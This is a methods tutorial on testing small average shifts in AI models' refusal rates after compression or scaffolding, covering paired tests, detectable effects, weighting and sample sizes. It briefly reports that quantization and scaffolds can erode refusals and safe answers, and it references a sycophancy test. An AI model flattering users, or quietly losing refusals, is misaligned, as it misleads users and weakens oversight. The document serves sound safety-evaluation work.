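# Testing for a small average change across models that differ widely

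## The problem and the quantities it involves

Evaluators of AI systems often measure a quantity in several models, apply the same change to every model, and measure again. They want to know whether the change shifted the quantity on average or whether the difference between the two rounds could be due to chance. Psychologists and clinical researchers have studied this kind of question for decades, using the statistics of repeated measurement. The question is harder to answer when the models' initial values differ widely and the change shifts each one only slightly.

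Suppose an evaluator gives six chat models the same list of harmful prompts. Each reply scores 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied, and a model's refusal rate is the average of its scores. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that got the user what the prompt asked for. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and counted a reply without one as a successful attack. Under a two-way rule like that, the two rates on the same prompts add up to 100%. They may not add up to 100% when the scorer has more than two labels. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a second language model as a judge that could also label a reply incoherent.

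The change in this example is compression. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and compression reduces the memory or computation they need. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Making a 4-bit copy means rounding every weight to one of sixteen values, which makes the copy about a quarter the size of the original. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a method that Chhabra and Khalili tested, also uses the strength of the signals that reach each weight. According to Kaya, people who run 4-bit copies usually check only that the copy is still capable, and assume that it still refuses the requests it should.

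Before compression, the six models refuse between about 40% and about 98% of the prompts. After compression, nearly every model's refusal rate is one or two percentage points lower. The mean rate falls by roughly one point, while the standard deviation among the models, which is roughly a model's typical distance from the mean, is around twenty points both before and after. The two means look the same on a chart with error bars based on that spread, and a test that treats the twelve rates as unrelated detects no difference.

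That comparison ignores which scores belong to the same model. If the evaluator shuffled the second column among the six models, both means and both standard deviations would stay the same, but the run of small decreases would disappear and some models would seem to jump by tens of points. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistics primer, gives an example with the same structure. One set of observations has a mean of 7.7 and a standard deviation of 0.95, and another has a mean of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The condition accounts for 26% of the variance that the analysis has to explain if different people produced the two sets, but 71% if the same people produced both, because the analysis can then first remove the lasting differences between people.

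Still, a run of small decreases is only suggestive. With 100 prompts, a single reply can shift the score by one point, and that reply can change for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Standard errors, tests and power

A refusal rate is measured on a finite list of prompts, and a different list would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. On that assumption, the standard error of a rate p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that refuses 80% of 400 prompts has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the shift in the example is no larger than the standard error of one model's rate.

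A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 76% to about 84%. An evaluator who builds intervals this way captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. The multiplier 1.96 is suitable for a large number of observations, such as 400 prompts, but is too small when the observations are six models. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people interpret such results, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstated the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

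A significance test assumes that the change has no average effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one the evaluator observed. People often misread it as the probability that the assumption is true. The evaluator chooses a significance level beforehand, usually 5%, and declares an effect when the p-value falls below it. Someone who keeps testing changes that do nothing will therefore wrongly declare an effect about one time in twenty. A significant shift may be too small to matter in practice, since with enough prompts even a tenth of a point becomes significant.

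A test can also miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a test finds an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. The minimum detectable effect, or MDE, is the smallest true effect that a test would find with a chosen power, usually 80%, given a fixed amount of data. When no formula fits, the evaluator can estimate the MDE by simulation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) repeated its test 1,000 times at each candidate effect size and took as the MDE the size at which 80% of the runs were significant.

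The MDE matters most when a study finds no significant effect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) points out that reports of a "small" quantization effect confuse the claim that the effect is small with the claim that the study could not have detected a small effect. In the example, a comparison of the two group means has an MDE of tens of points, so the evaluator would have seen a non-significant result with or without a two-point drop in refusals.

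The MDE depends on the variance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that, at fixed error rates, greater variance requires more observations. But with several models and many prompts, the variance has more than one source, and "more observations" could mean more prompts or more models.

### An equation for the scores

Write y for the refusal rate that the evaluator records for model i in one of the two rounds:

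y = μ + a_i + c(δ + b_i) + noise

The switch c is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The average baseline μ is the models' mean true refusal rate before the change, and a_i is model i's own baseline minus μ. When c is 1, model i's true refusal rate shifts by δ + b_i, where δ is the average effect across all the models and b_i is the difference between model i's shift and that average.

Suppose, for example, that μ is 75% and model i has a baseline of 60%, so a_i is −15 points. Compression lowers the rate by 1.5 points on average across models (δ = −1.5) but by only 1 point for this model (b_i = +0.5), so its true rate falls from 60% to 59%. On 400 prompts, the evaluator might record 61.5% before compression and 58.75% after, a measured shift of −2.75 points that differs from the true shift of −1 point because of noise.

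Recorded scores vary from three sources. Models differ in their baselines, a_i, whose variance, σ_a², is called the baseline variance. They also differ in their responses to the change, b_i, whose variance, τ², is called the effect variance or the model-by-condition interaction variance. The third source is sampling noise, which comes from the finite list of prompts and, if the models generate text with some randomness, from the particular replies they gave.

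Using the same prompts in both rounds cancels part of this noise. If the prompts happen to be easy to refuse, this raises both refusal rates but barely changes the shift. The remaining noise in the shift comes from prompts whose label changes between the two versions of a model. The share of these prompts is the disagreement rate, ρ_d. If 10 replies in 100 change label, six from refusal to compliance and four the other way, the disagreement rate is 10% and the shift is only −2 points. Many labels can change without any net effect. When Kaya compared three models with 8-bit copies, a much milder compression than 4-bit, labels changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, while the rates moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Two of the models reproduced their text exactly when Kaya ran the same weights again, so random generation was not the cause. Kaya's explanation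 is that many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny perturbation changes an early word and therefore the rest of the reply.

The equation is standard, and other fields call the a_i random intercepts and the b_i random slopes. "Random" means that the units in the study are treated as a sample from a larger population. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an evaluation of language models in many languages, applies the same structure to model families rather than individual models. Each family has its own intercept, for its baseline accuracy, and its own slope, because extra size may help one family more than another. Treating the models as fixed suits a ranking of particular models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this and treats only the questions as random.

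Estimating the slopes takes more than one observation per model in each round. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, warns that slope variance cannot be distinguished from random error when each unit has a single observation per condition. An evaluator who keeps only one percentage per model and round, without the number of prompts behind it, has the same problem and cannot tell whether differences between the models' measured shifts are real or noise. Records of every prompt solve this, because the changed labels within a model show how noisy its shift is. Subtracting that noise from the observed spread of shifts gives an estimate of τ². Economists make the same correction in trials that run at many hospitals or schools. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) explains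 it for trials with only a few people at each site.

### Baseline variance and effect variance

A researcher who says that a small effect will be hard to find because "between-model variance is large" may mean the variance of the models' baselines, σ_a², or the variance of their shifts, τ². In the example, σ_a² is large and τ² is small, because the six models' baselines cover almost sixty points while their shifts differ by a point or two. Six other models might all refuse about 80% of the prompts before compression, then shift by anything from a 12-point fall to a 13-point rise, with an average fall of 1.5 points. Their σ_a² would be tiny and their τ² large, although the average effect would be about the same as in the example.

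The two panels need different remedies. Baseline variance does no harm once the evaluator compares each model with itself, because a_i is present in both rounds and cancels out of the shift. Sampling noise is then the main limit on the test of the first panel, and more prompts reduce it. Comparing each model with itself does not remove effect variance, because b_i appears only after the change. More prompts do not remove it either; they only measure more precisely how much the shifts of the six models differ. If the claim is about a wider class of models, the evaluator of the second panel needs more models. Even a precise average would describe that panel badly, because hardly any model in it moved by close to 1.5 points.

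Published shifts sometimes resemble the second panel more than the first. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed eight small models to 4 bits and recorded changes in non-refusal from −1.2 to +18.5 points, with an average of 4.7.

The effect variance, τ², depends on the change being tested as well as on the models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested several quantization formats on the same six models. Under Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate, as scored by an LLM judge, changed by more than 2.73 points. Under GPTQ, another 4-bit format, the largest change was 51.36 points. An estimate of τ² from one compression method is therefore a poor guide to its value for another, even for the same models.

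The two variances can also be linked. A model that refuses 98% of the prompts can gain at most two points, while one that refuses 40% can move a long way in either direction. If a change tends to raise refusals, models near 100% will respond less because they have little room to rise, so a panel with widely scattered baselines will have some effect variance as a result.

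## Deciding which average to test

The claim "compression lowers refusal rates" can refer to several averages. The same scores can give a negative or a positive average effect, depending on how much weight each model gets and whether the shifts are measured in percentage points or in odds. It is best to choose the weights and scale before seeing the data, because afterwards the version that gives the hoped-for result will tend to look like the natural one.

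### The tested models or a wider class

Suppose six models' refusal rates shift by −6, −5, −3, 0, +1 and +1 points, an average of −2. Each model answered enough prompts for its shift to have a standard error of about 1 point. If the noise is independent from model to model, the average has a standard error of 1/√6, or about 0.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to −1.2. The evaluator can conclude that the average refusal rate of these six models fell. This is a fixed-set claim, meaning it covers only these six models, so a seventh model's result could not make it false.

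The evaluator may prefer to make a population claim, that models of this kind lose refusals, which treats the six as a sample from a wider class. Another six might have included more models like the last three, so the uncertainty now has to include how much the shifts vary between models. Their standard deviation is 3.1 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 1.3. With six observations the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −5.3 to +1.3. Because this interval includes zero, the data do not support the population claim, even though they support the fixed-set claim.

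The gap can be very large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work on a task. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and then combine the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁶ in a regression that treated the models as fixed. The individual models shifted by −15.5 (Claude Opus 4.6), −15.1 (DeepSeek V3.2), −6.9 (GPT-5.2), −6.1 (Mistral Large 2), +0.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) and +0.9 points (Llama 4). A t-test on those six numbers, which compares their average with their spread, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Map-reduce clearly lowered the average for these six models, but the evidence that it would do so for other leading models is much weaker.

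Psychologists had this argument about the words used in experiments. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s usually treated the people in an experiment as a sample, but analysed the words as if there were no others. Herbert Clark criticised this practice in 1973, calling it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier author, Coleman. One experimenter believes that people perform some task, such as spelling, better with nouns than with verbs. Another believes the opposite, and in fact there is no difference. Each draws a random list of nouns and verbs and tests people on it. If one list happens to have easy nouns and the other easy verbs, both experimenters can get a significant result, and each will be right about their own list. Testing more people would make both more confident without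 teaching them anything about nouns and verbs in general.

Clark said that "almost everyone" in language research had made this mistake, as quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that tests which treat either the people or the words as fixed could, in extreme cases, have at least ten times their intended false-positive rate, raising a nominal 5% to 50% or more.

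In a compression study, the models are like Clark's words and the prompts are like his participants, so extra prompts cannot make up for having few models. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pet-food maker who compares two recipes over 56 meals but has only seven cats. Since a cat may prefer one recipe, the maker has to judge the average preference against how much preferences vary from cat to cat.

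A regression can treat the models as "random" and still leave τ² out of the uncertainty. This happens when it has a random intercept for each model but no random slopes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment on six language models, first treats them as a fixed set and then repeats the analysis with a random intercept for each model, to treat them as a sample. Barr and colleagues warn that intercept-only analyses can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when the same units appear in both conditions. Random effects can also have a purely practical purpose. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 models in 54 languages, uses them because hundreds of separately estimated interactions would be unstable.

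A sceptic can reply that nobody samples language models at random. Gringras picked six from as diverse a range of providers as possible, and someone who tests compressed models may take popular ones that fit on the available hardware. There is no complete list to draw from, and the models that people will use next year do not exist yet. On this view, the population interval describes a random draw that never took place, and the evaluator should report only on the six models. Psychologists have defended treating words as fixed on related grounds. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) accepts that this may be justified when the experimenter has controlled how much the items vary. Such control is hard to achieve with models, because nobody knows how a model will respond to compression before compressing it.

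The sceptic is right when the decision concerns only the tested models, as when a company is about to deploy those six, but this does not help an evaluator whose headline is that quantization harms safety. Readers will apply the headline to other models, and using the fixed-set interval for that purpose assumes that τ² is zero. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, argues that a verbal claim and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. An evaluator who wants the wider claim can define the class narrowly, such as open chat models below a certain size, and present the interval as valid if the panel resembles a random draw from that class. Choosing models for convenience may add a bias that the interval does not include, and using several models from one family makes the interval too narrow unless the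 analysis allows for their similarity.

The same choice arises for prompts. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the population. Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. When Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words, it was right 48.2% of the time. Rewording the question raised this to 76.2%, and using a different pair of words in the list lowered it to 29.6%. Each figure came from 500 trials, for which the usual margin of error is about 4 points.

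### How much each model counts

An average also needs weights. The three invented models below differ in how precisely the evaluator measured them and in how much people use them.

| Model | Shift (points) | Standard error (points) | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 2 | 80% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 15% |
| C | +1 | 0.5 | 5% |

With equal weights, the average effect is −2 points, which is the expected shift for one of the three models picked at random. Weighting by use gives −4.9 points, the expected shift for a user request picked at random. Weighting by precision, where each shift's weight is the inverse of its squared standard error, gives +0.3 points.

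Precision weights give the least noisy estimate if all models have the same true shift. If the true shifts differ, the weighted average has no obvious meaning, because the weights depend on how many prompts each model received and how often its labels changed. A model that refuses nearly everything often has few changed labels, so its standard error is small and its weight is large. Researchers who combine clinical trials usually deal with this by adding τ² to each squared standard error. If τ is 3 points, the weights in the example become almost equal and the average is −1.6.

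The three averages agree, apart from noise, when every model shifts by the same amount. They differ when the heavily weighted models shift differently from the rest, as model A does here. Equal weights are the natural choice for a claim about models. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test in several languages, uses equal weights and bases its language comparisons on one paired difference per model. Weights by use are better for a claim about the harm that a service's users will encounter, if the evaluator has usage figures. None of these averages suits a claim about an attacker who can choose the model, since the attacker will pick the one that lost the most refusals.

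Pooling all responses is also a choice of weights. Gringras's six map-reduce shifts average −7.0 points with equal weights and −7.3 when pooled. Gemini 3 Pro, which gained a little, has fewer responses in the pool because an older Gemini model answered 2,000 of the questions by mistake and Gringras excluded those answers. Pooling also weights the benchmarks by length, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different average from the same models. Under map-reduce, scores fell by 19.3 points on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and rose by 0.4 on the 500 questions of the sycophancy test, which measures whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

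### Percentage points or odds

Suppose compression lowers one model's refusal rate from 98% to 96% and another's from 60% to 58%. Both rates fall by 2 percentage points, so each model would comply with 200 more of every 10,000 harmful requests. But the first model now complies twice as often as before, while the second complies only 5% more often.

Odds express this difference. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. When the refusal rate falls from 98% to 96%, the odds of not refusing rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.04/0.96, a factor of about 2.04. When it falls from 60% to 58%, they rise from 0.40/0.60 to 0.42/0.58, a factor of about 1.09. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns these factors into increases of 0.71 and 0.08.

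The choice of scale can create effect variance or remove it. The table shows three models under two hypothetical changes. One takes 2 points from every model, and the other doubles every model's odds of not refusing.

| Baseline refusal rate | Factor on the odds of not refusing, if every model loses 2 points | Shift in points, if every model's odds of not refusing double |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.04 | −1.9 |
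| 80% | 1.13 | −13.3 |
| 60% | 1.09 | −17.1 |

An evaluator who reports that models respond differently to compression should say on which scale, because τ² can be zero on one scale and not on another. If every model loses 2 points, τ² is zero in points but not in log-odds. It is zero in log-odds if every model's odds double, although the shifts in points then differ by up to 15. The scale need not be given when some models rise and others fall, since no change of scale can make a gain equal to a loss. Under map-reduce, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

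The sign of the average change can depend on the scale. Suppose one model's refusal rate rises from 98% to 99% while another's falls from 60% to 56%. The average refusal rate falls by 1.5 percentage points. But the average log-odds of refusal rises, because halving the first model's non-refusal rate from 2% to 1% changes the log-odds more than the second model's four-point drop does.

The order of averaging also matters for odds. If the odds of not refusing double for each of the three models in the table, the odds calculated from their average refusal rate rise by a factor of only 1.76. Gringras's results show a similar gap. The pooled rates of safe answers, 75.9% directly and 68.6% under map-reduce, give an odds ratio of 0.69. The regression, which compares answers within the same model and benchmark, gives 0.64. Anyone who reports an odds ratio has to state whether it comes from pooled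 rates or from comparisons within models and benchmarks.

Floor and ceiling effects complicate both scales. A model that already refuses every prompt can't refuse more, and it may become less cautious without its refusal rate falling if the prompts are so blatant that it still refuses them all. Harder prompts would reveal the change. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. The log-odds regression in *Lumen-bench* therefore had to leave out the three safest models, which never produced a harmful outcome, and estimate its average effect from the other 27.

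Some analysts avoid the infinite values by adding half a reply to each count, but the result then depends on the number of prompts. If a model goes from no failures to 2 in 100, the adjusted odds rise by a factor of about 5. If it goes from none to 20 in 1,000, the same change in the rate, the adjusted odds rise by a factor of about 42.

Percentage points are the better scale when the decision depends on how many harmful requests will get an answer. Log-odds may be better when the evaluator expects a change to affect all models equally and wants to compare models with very different baselines. Reporting both, as Gringras does, is useful, but the main test should use the scale the evaluator chose beforehand.

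### What counts as the treatment

"4-bit" describes how much space a weight takes up, but not how the software chose the rounded values, whether it kept some layers at higher precision, or whether it used sample text to guide the rounding. Different 4-bit quantizers can have very different effects on the same models, as Kadadekar found with Q4_K_M and GPTQ.

An evaluator might test one build, meaning the particular compressed file that users download. This suits a decision about whether to release that file, and the result applies to that file. Someone who wants to make a claim about a method, such as GPTQ, should fix its settings or vary them deliberately, since two people can produce different GPTQ copies of the same model. A claim about bit width extends across methods, so the methods are a sample, just as the models are. A study that makes such a claim from many models but only one method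 repeats Clark's fallacy with methods.

The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two rounds. Gringras says the estimates apply to each scaffold together with its internal prompts, because the study could not separate their effects. The map-reduce scaffold also removed the answer options from most of the sub-questions, so the model often had to answer open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. In a separate experiment with matched items, open questions raised the measured share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 points. The scoring method changed along with the format, so the models' behaviour may not account for the whole increase.

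Compression studies carry a similar risk if the compressed copy runs in different software, with a different system prompt or a lower limit on reply length. The evaluator should keep these the same in both rounds or describe the treatment as compression plus the other changes.

### Direction and the smallest effect that matters

A two-sided test can detect a shift in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect a shift only in the direction the evaluator names. At the 5% level with many observations, the one-sided test requires an estimate 1.645 standard errors from zero in that direction, instead of 1.96. For 80% power, it needs about a fifth fewer observations.

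A one-sided test is legitimate only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the data. The map-reduce shifts give a p-value of about 0.06 in a two-sided t-test across the six models, and about 0.03 in a one-sided test for a loss. An evaluator who switched tests after seeing the 0.06 would turn a non-significant result into a significant one without any new evidence. An evaluator who always tests in the direction of the estimate, at the 5% level, will declare an effect about 10% of the time when there is none.

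One-sided tests suit decisions in which a gain and no change lead to the same action. A developer who will release a compressed model unless it refuses fewer harmful requests only needs to test for a drop in refusals. If a large rise would also matter, for example because the model might then refuse harmless requests, the developer should use a two-sided test or measure refusals of harmless requests separately. Two-sided tests are the safer default for research on whether compression changes behaviour, since the researcher also wants to know the direction of any change.

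The evaluator also needs to choose the smallest effect that would change the decision. Suppose a service receives 50,000 harmful requests a month, so each percentage-point drop in the refusal rate means 500 more harmful answers. If the operator would accept 500 more but not 1,000, the smallest effect that matters is between 1 and 2 points, and a study with an MDE of 5 points cannot reliably detect it. This threshold has to use the same weights and scale as the average, which here means percentage points weighted by use.

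Before collecting the data, Gringras registered such a threshold, a margin of 2 points either way. In ReAct, another of the scaffolds, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 133. The p-value was 0.017, but the effect was within the margin.

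## How many prompts each model needs

To detect a drop of 1 or 2 points in the refusal rate, an operator has to measure each model's shift at least that precisely. Using more prompts makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reduce real differences between models. How many prompts a model needs depends mainly on how often the change alters a label, in either direction.

### The noise in one model's shift

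Suppose both versions of a model answer the same n prompts. For each prompt, let D be the score after compression minus the score before. D is −1 if the model stopped refusing, +1 if it started refusing and 0 if the label stayed the same. The measured shift is the average of D. Because there is only one model, δ here is that model's true shift, with no separate b_i.

A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. D² is 1 when the label changes and 0 when it does not, so its average is the disagreement rate, ρ_d. The average of D is δ. Therefore

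Var(D) = ρ_d − δ²

and the standard error of the measured shift is √((ρ_d − δ²)/n). With a disagreement rate of 10% and a shift of −2 points, the variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. On 100 prompts that gives a standard error of 3.2 points, which is larger than the 2-point shift.

If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For 80% power, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. Adding the two multipliers and dropping the tiny δ² gives an upper limit on the MDE:

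MDE ≤ (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})√(ρ_d/n) ≈ 2.80√(ρ_d/n)

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. Statisticians developed this kind of calculation for matched pairs in the 1960s, and Zhuang and colleagues adapted it to compression studies. The table shows the results for four disagreement rates.

| Disagreement rate | MDE with 100 prompts (points) | MDE with 500 prompts (points) | Prompts to detect 2 points | Prompts to detect 1 point |
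|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.9 | 2.2 | 590 | 2,350 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 2.8 | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1,960 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 5.6 | 3,920 | 15,700 |

Halving the MDE takes four times as many prompts. The refusal rate limits ρ_d, although it does not appear in the formula. When a label changes, one of the two versions must have complied, so ρ_d cannot exceed the sum of their compliance rates. For a model that refuses 98% of prompts before compression and 97% after, ρ_d is at most 5%.

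Two changes tested on the same questions can therefore have different MDEs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, compared the effects of adding evidence to the prompt and selecting different frames. Adding evidence changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a gain of 3.0 points from added evidence was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from frame selection on the same number of questions.

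### Shared prompts and separate prompts

If each version gets its own random list of prompts, the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the base rate. At a refusal rate of 85%, each label has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the sum for the two versions, 0.255, replaces ρ_d in the paired formula. Detecting a 1-point shift then takes about 20,000 prompts per version, or 40,000 replies in total. With shared prompts and a disagreement rate of 10%, it takes 15,700 replies.

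*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired sample-size calculations for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. In theory this factor is 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. A model and its compressed copy will usually agree more than two unrelated models do, so the factor should often be larger in a compression study. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores and is therefore paired.

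Planning software can give the larger number without warning. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a quick sample-size calculation for two separate proportions. The library's simulation option is the better choice for a paired study because it accepts a correlation between the two models.

### When only a few labels change

The multiplier of 2.80 relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when few labels change. An exact test instead calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if changes in both directions were equally likely. Five changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, and six give 3.1%. The evaluator therefore needs at least six changed labels to get a significant result at the 5% level, however many prompts there were.

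*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, used 60 tasks per benchmark, so no observed difference below 10 points could be statistically significant. A true improvement of 5 points had a 7.9% chance of producing a significant result, and 80% power would have required 157 tasks.

The same study estimates that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 800 tasks, about a tenth of the 7,850 in the table above. Its figures match a calculation that assumes every changed result is an improvement, so a 1-point gain means a disagreement rate of 1%. A compression study needs most of its prompts because of changes in opposite directions that cancel one another out.

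*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, states the required sample size as a number of changed labels, about 30 to detect a 3-to-1 split. At a disagreement rate of 10%, an evaluator needs 300 prompts to get 30 changed labels, and a 3-to-1 split among them is a shift of 5 points. The approximate formula gives 5.1 points. The protocol's refusal test has only 50 pairs of prompts, so 60% of the pairs would have to disagree to reach 30. *Qistas* therefore treats it as a test for strong asymmetries.

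Stricter significance levels raise the multiplier. At the 1% level it is 3.42, so reaching the same MDE takes about 1.5 times as many prompts as at 5%. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses the 1% level. With 322 items, its MDE is 3.3 points if two systems disagree on 3% of items and 9.5 points if they disagree on 25%. A single language has about 26 items and an MDE of up to 34 points, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested many possible biases and tightened the level to about 0.1% to compensate. Between 5% and 20% of its pairs disagreed, and even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs its MDE was 4 to 5 points.

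### An audit of 4-bit models

Zhuang and colleagues tested the bound on the open models OPT-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured accuracy, not refusals, on the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Easy, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. They ran each model at 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen values suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution. Each model answered 500 questions per benchmark, in five batches of 100. The largest change was a 3.2-point drop in OPT's accuracy on WinoGrande.

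Zhuang and colleagues did not keep the results for individual questions, so they could not count the changed answers and had to assume a value for ρ_d. If it was 10%, the MDE was 4.0 points and all 16 changes were below it. If it was 5%, the MDE was 2.8 points and OPT's loss was above it.

A change below the MDE can still be significant, because significance starts at 1.96 standard errors and the MDE is 2.80. OPT lost 16 more questions than it gained. By the normal approximation, that loss would be significant at the 5% level if no more than 66 of the 500 answers (about 13%) changed. But it was the largest of 16 changes, and chance alone produces about one significant result in every 20 tests. The missing records would have allowed a proper test of OPT's loss, but they would not have removed the problem of testing many models.

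In the two larger models, all eight changes were losses of 0.4 to 0.8 points. If the results were independent, the chance of eight losses would be 1 in 256. But the four benchmarks tested the same two compressed models, so the results are not independent, and Zhuang and colleagues consider that figure too optimistic.

Their data also show why the spread between batches is a poor measure of noise in a comparison like this. In 25 of 32 cases, the standard deviation between batches was within 1.5 points of √(p(1 − p)/100), the value that chance would produce for a score of p on 100 questions. That is the noise in one version's score on one batch, which is much larger than the noise in a paired change over all 500 questions.

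The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as compression did. A model's accuracy on the same 50 MMLU questions varied by 2 to 10 points across three templates. These ranges are rough, since 10 points is only five answers, but they are still a good reason to use exactly the same template for both versions of a model.

### Estimating the disagreement rate

A pilot can replace the assumed ρ_d with a measured one. The evaluator gives both versions a random sample of the prompts and counts the changed labels. Suppose 12 labels change on 200 prompts, a rate of 6%. The upper end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for that rate is about 10%. To detect a 2-point shift, the evaluator would need about 1,180 prompts at a rate of 6% and 2,000 at a rate of 10%, so it is safer to plan for 2,000.

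The evaluator should not use the pilot to choose what size of effect to look for. With 12 changed labels in 200, the standard error of the shift is 1.7 points, so a pilot could easily show a 3-point drop when the true shift is zero. The pilot prompts can stay in the main study if the evaluator looks only at how many labels changed, because that count doesn't show whether refusals rose or fell.

It also helps to run the original model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true effect is zero. Any labels that differ between the two runs are noise that would be there even if compression did nothing. The evaluator needs a separate pilot to estimate the disagreement rate between the original and the compressed copy, since that rate depends on the model and on how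 strongly it is compressed.

Zhuang and colleagues recommend writing down the assumed ρ_d before the main study and checking it afterwards. If the upper end of the new interval is above the assumed rate, the evaluator recalculates the MDE with that upper value. This can happen even when the observed rate is below the assumed one. For example, if an evaluator assumes 10% and then finds 45 changed labels in 500, or 9%, the upper end is 11.8% and the MDE rises from 4.0 to 4.3 points.

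### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. A list of 400 harmful prompts might consist of 40 requests with ten wordings each. If compression makes a model answer one wording, it will probably make the model answer several others, so the ten wordings provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping prompts reduces the effective sample size. For groups of m prompts, it is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the correlation between values of D within a group. With ten wordings per group and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 108 independent ones. At a disagreement rate of 10%, this raises the MDE from 4.4 points to 8.5.

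Design effects can be much larger than that. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether models edit code better when each review comment quotes the line it refers to. Seven models did 36 tasks with and without the quoted lines, 13 times each, which gave 468 pairs per model. Each group was the 13 runs of one task, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers it was 10.3, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 45 independent pairs. Lamberti had planned the study as if all pairs were independent. The final analysis averages the runs of each task and compares the 36 tasks, and Lamberti notes that more tasks would raise its power but more runs would not.

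Miller found the same problem in benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error of a model's score tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping by passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. These increases are for single models' scores. In a paired comparison, some of the shared difficulty cancels, so the evaluator should calculate the ICC from D, not from the scores.

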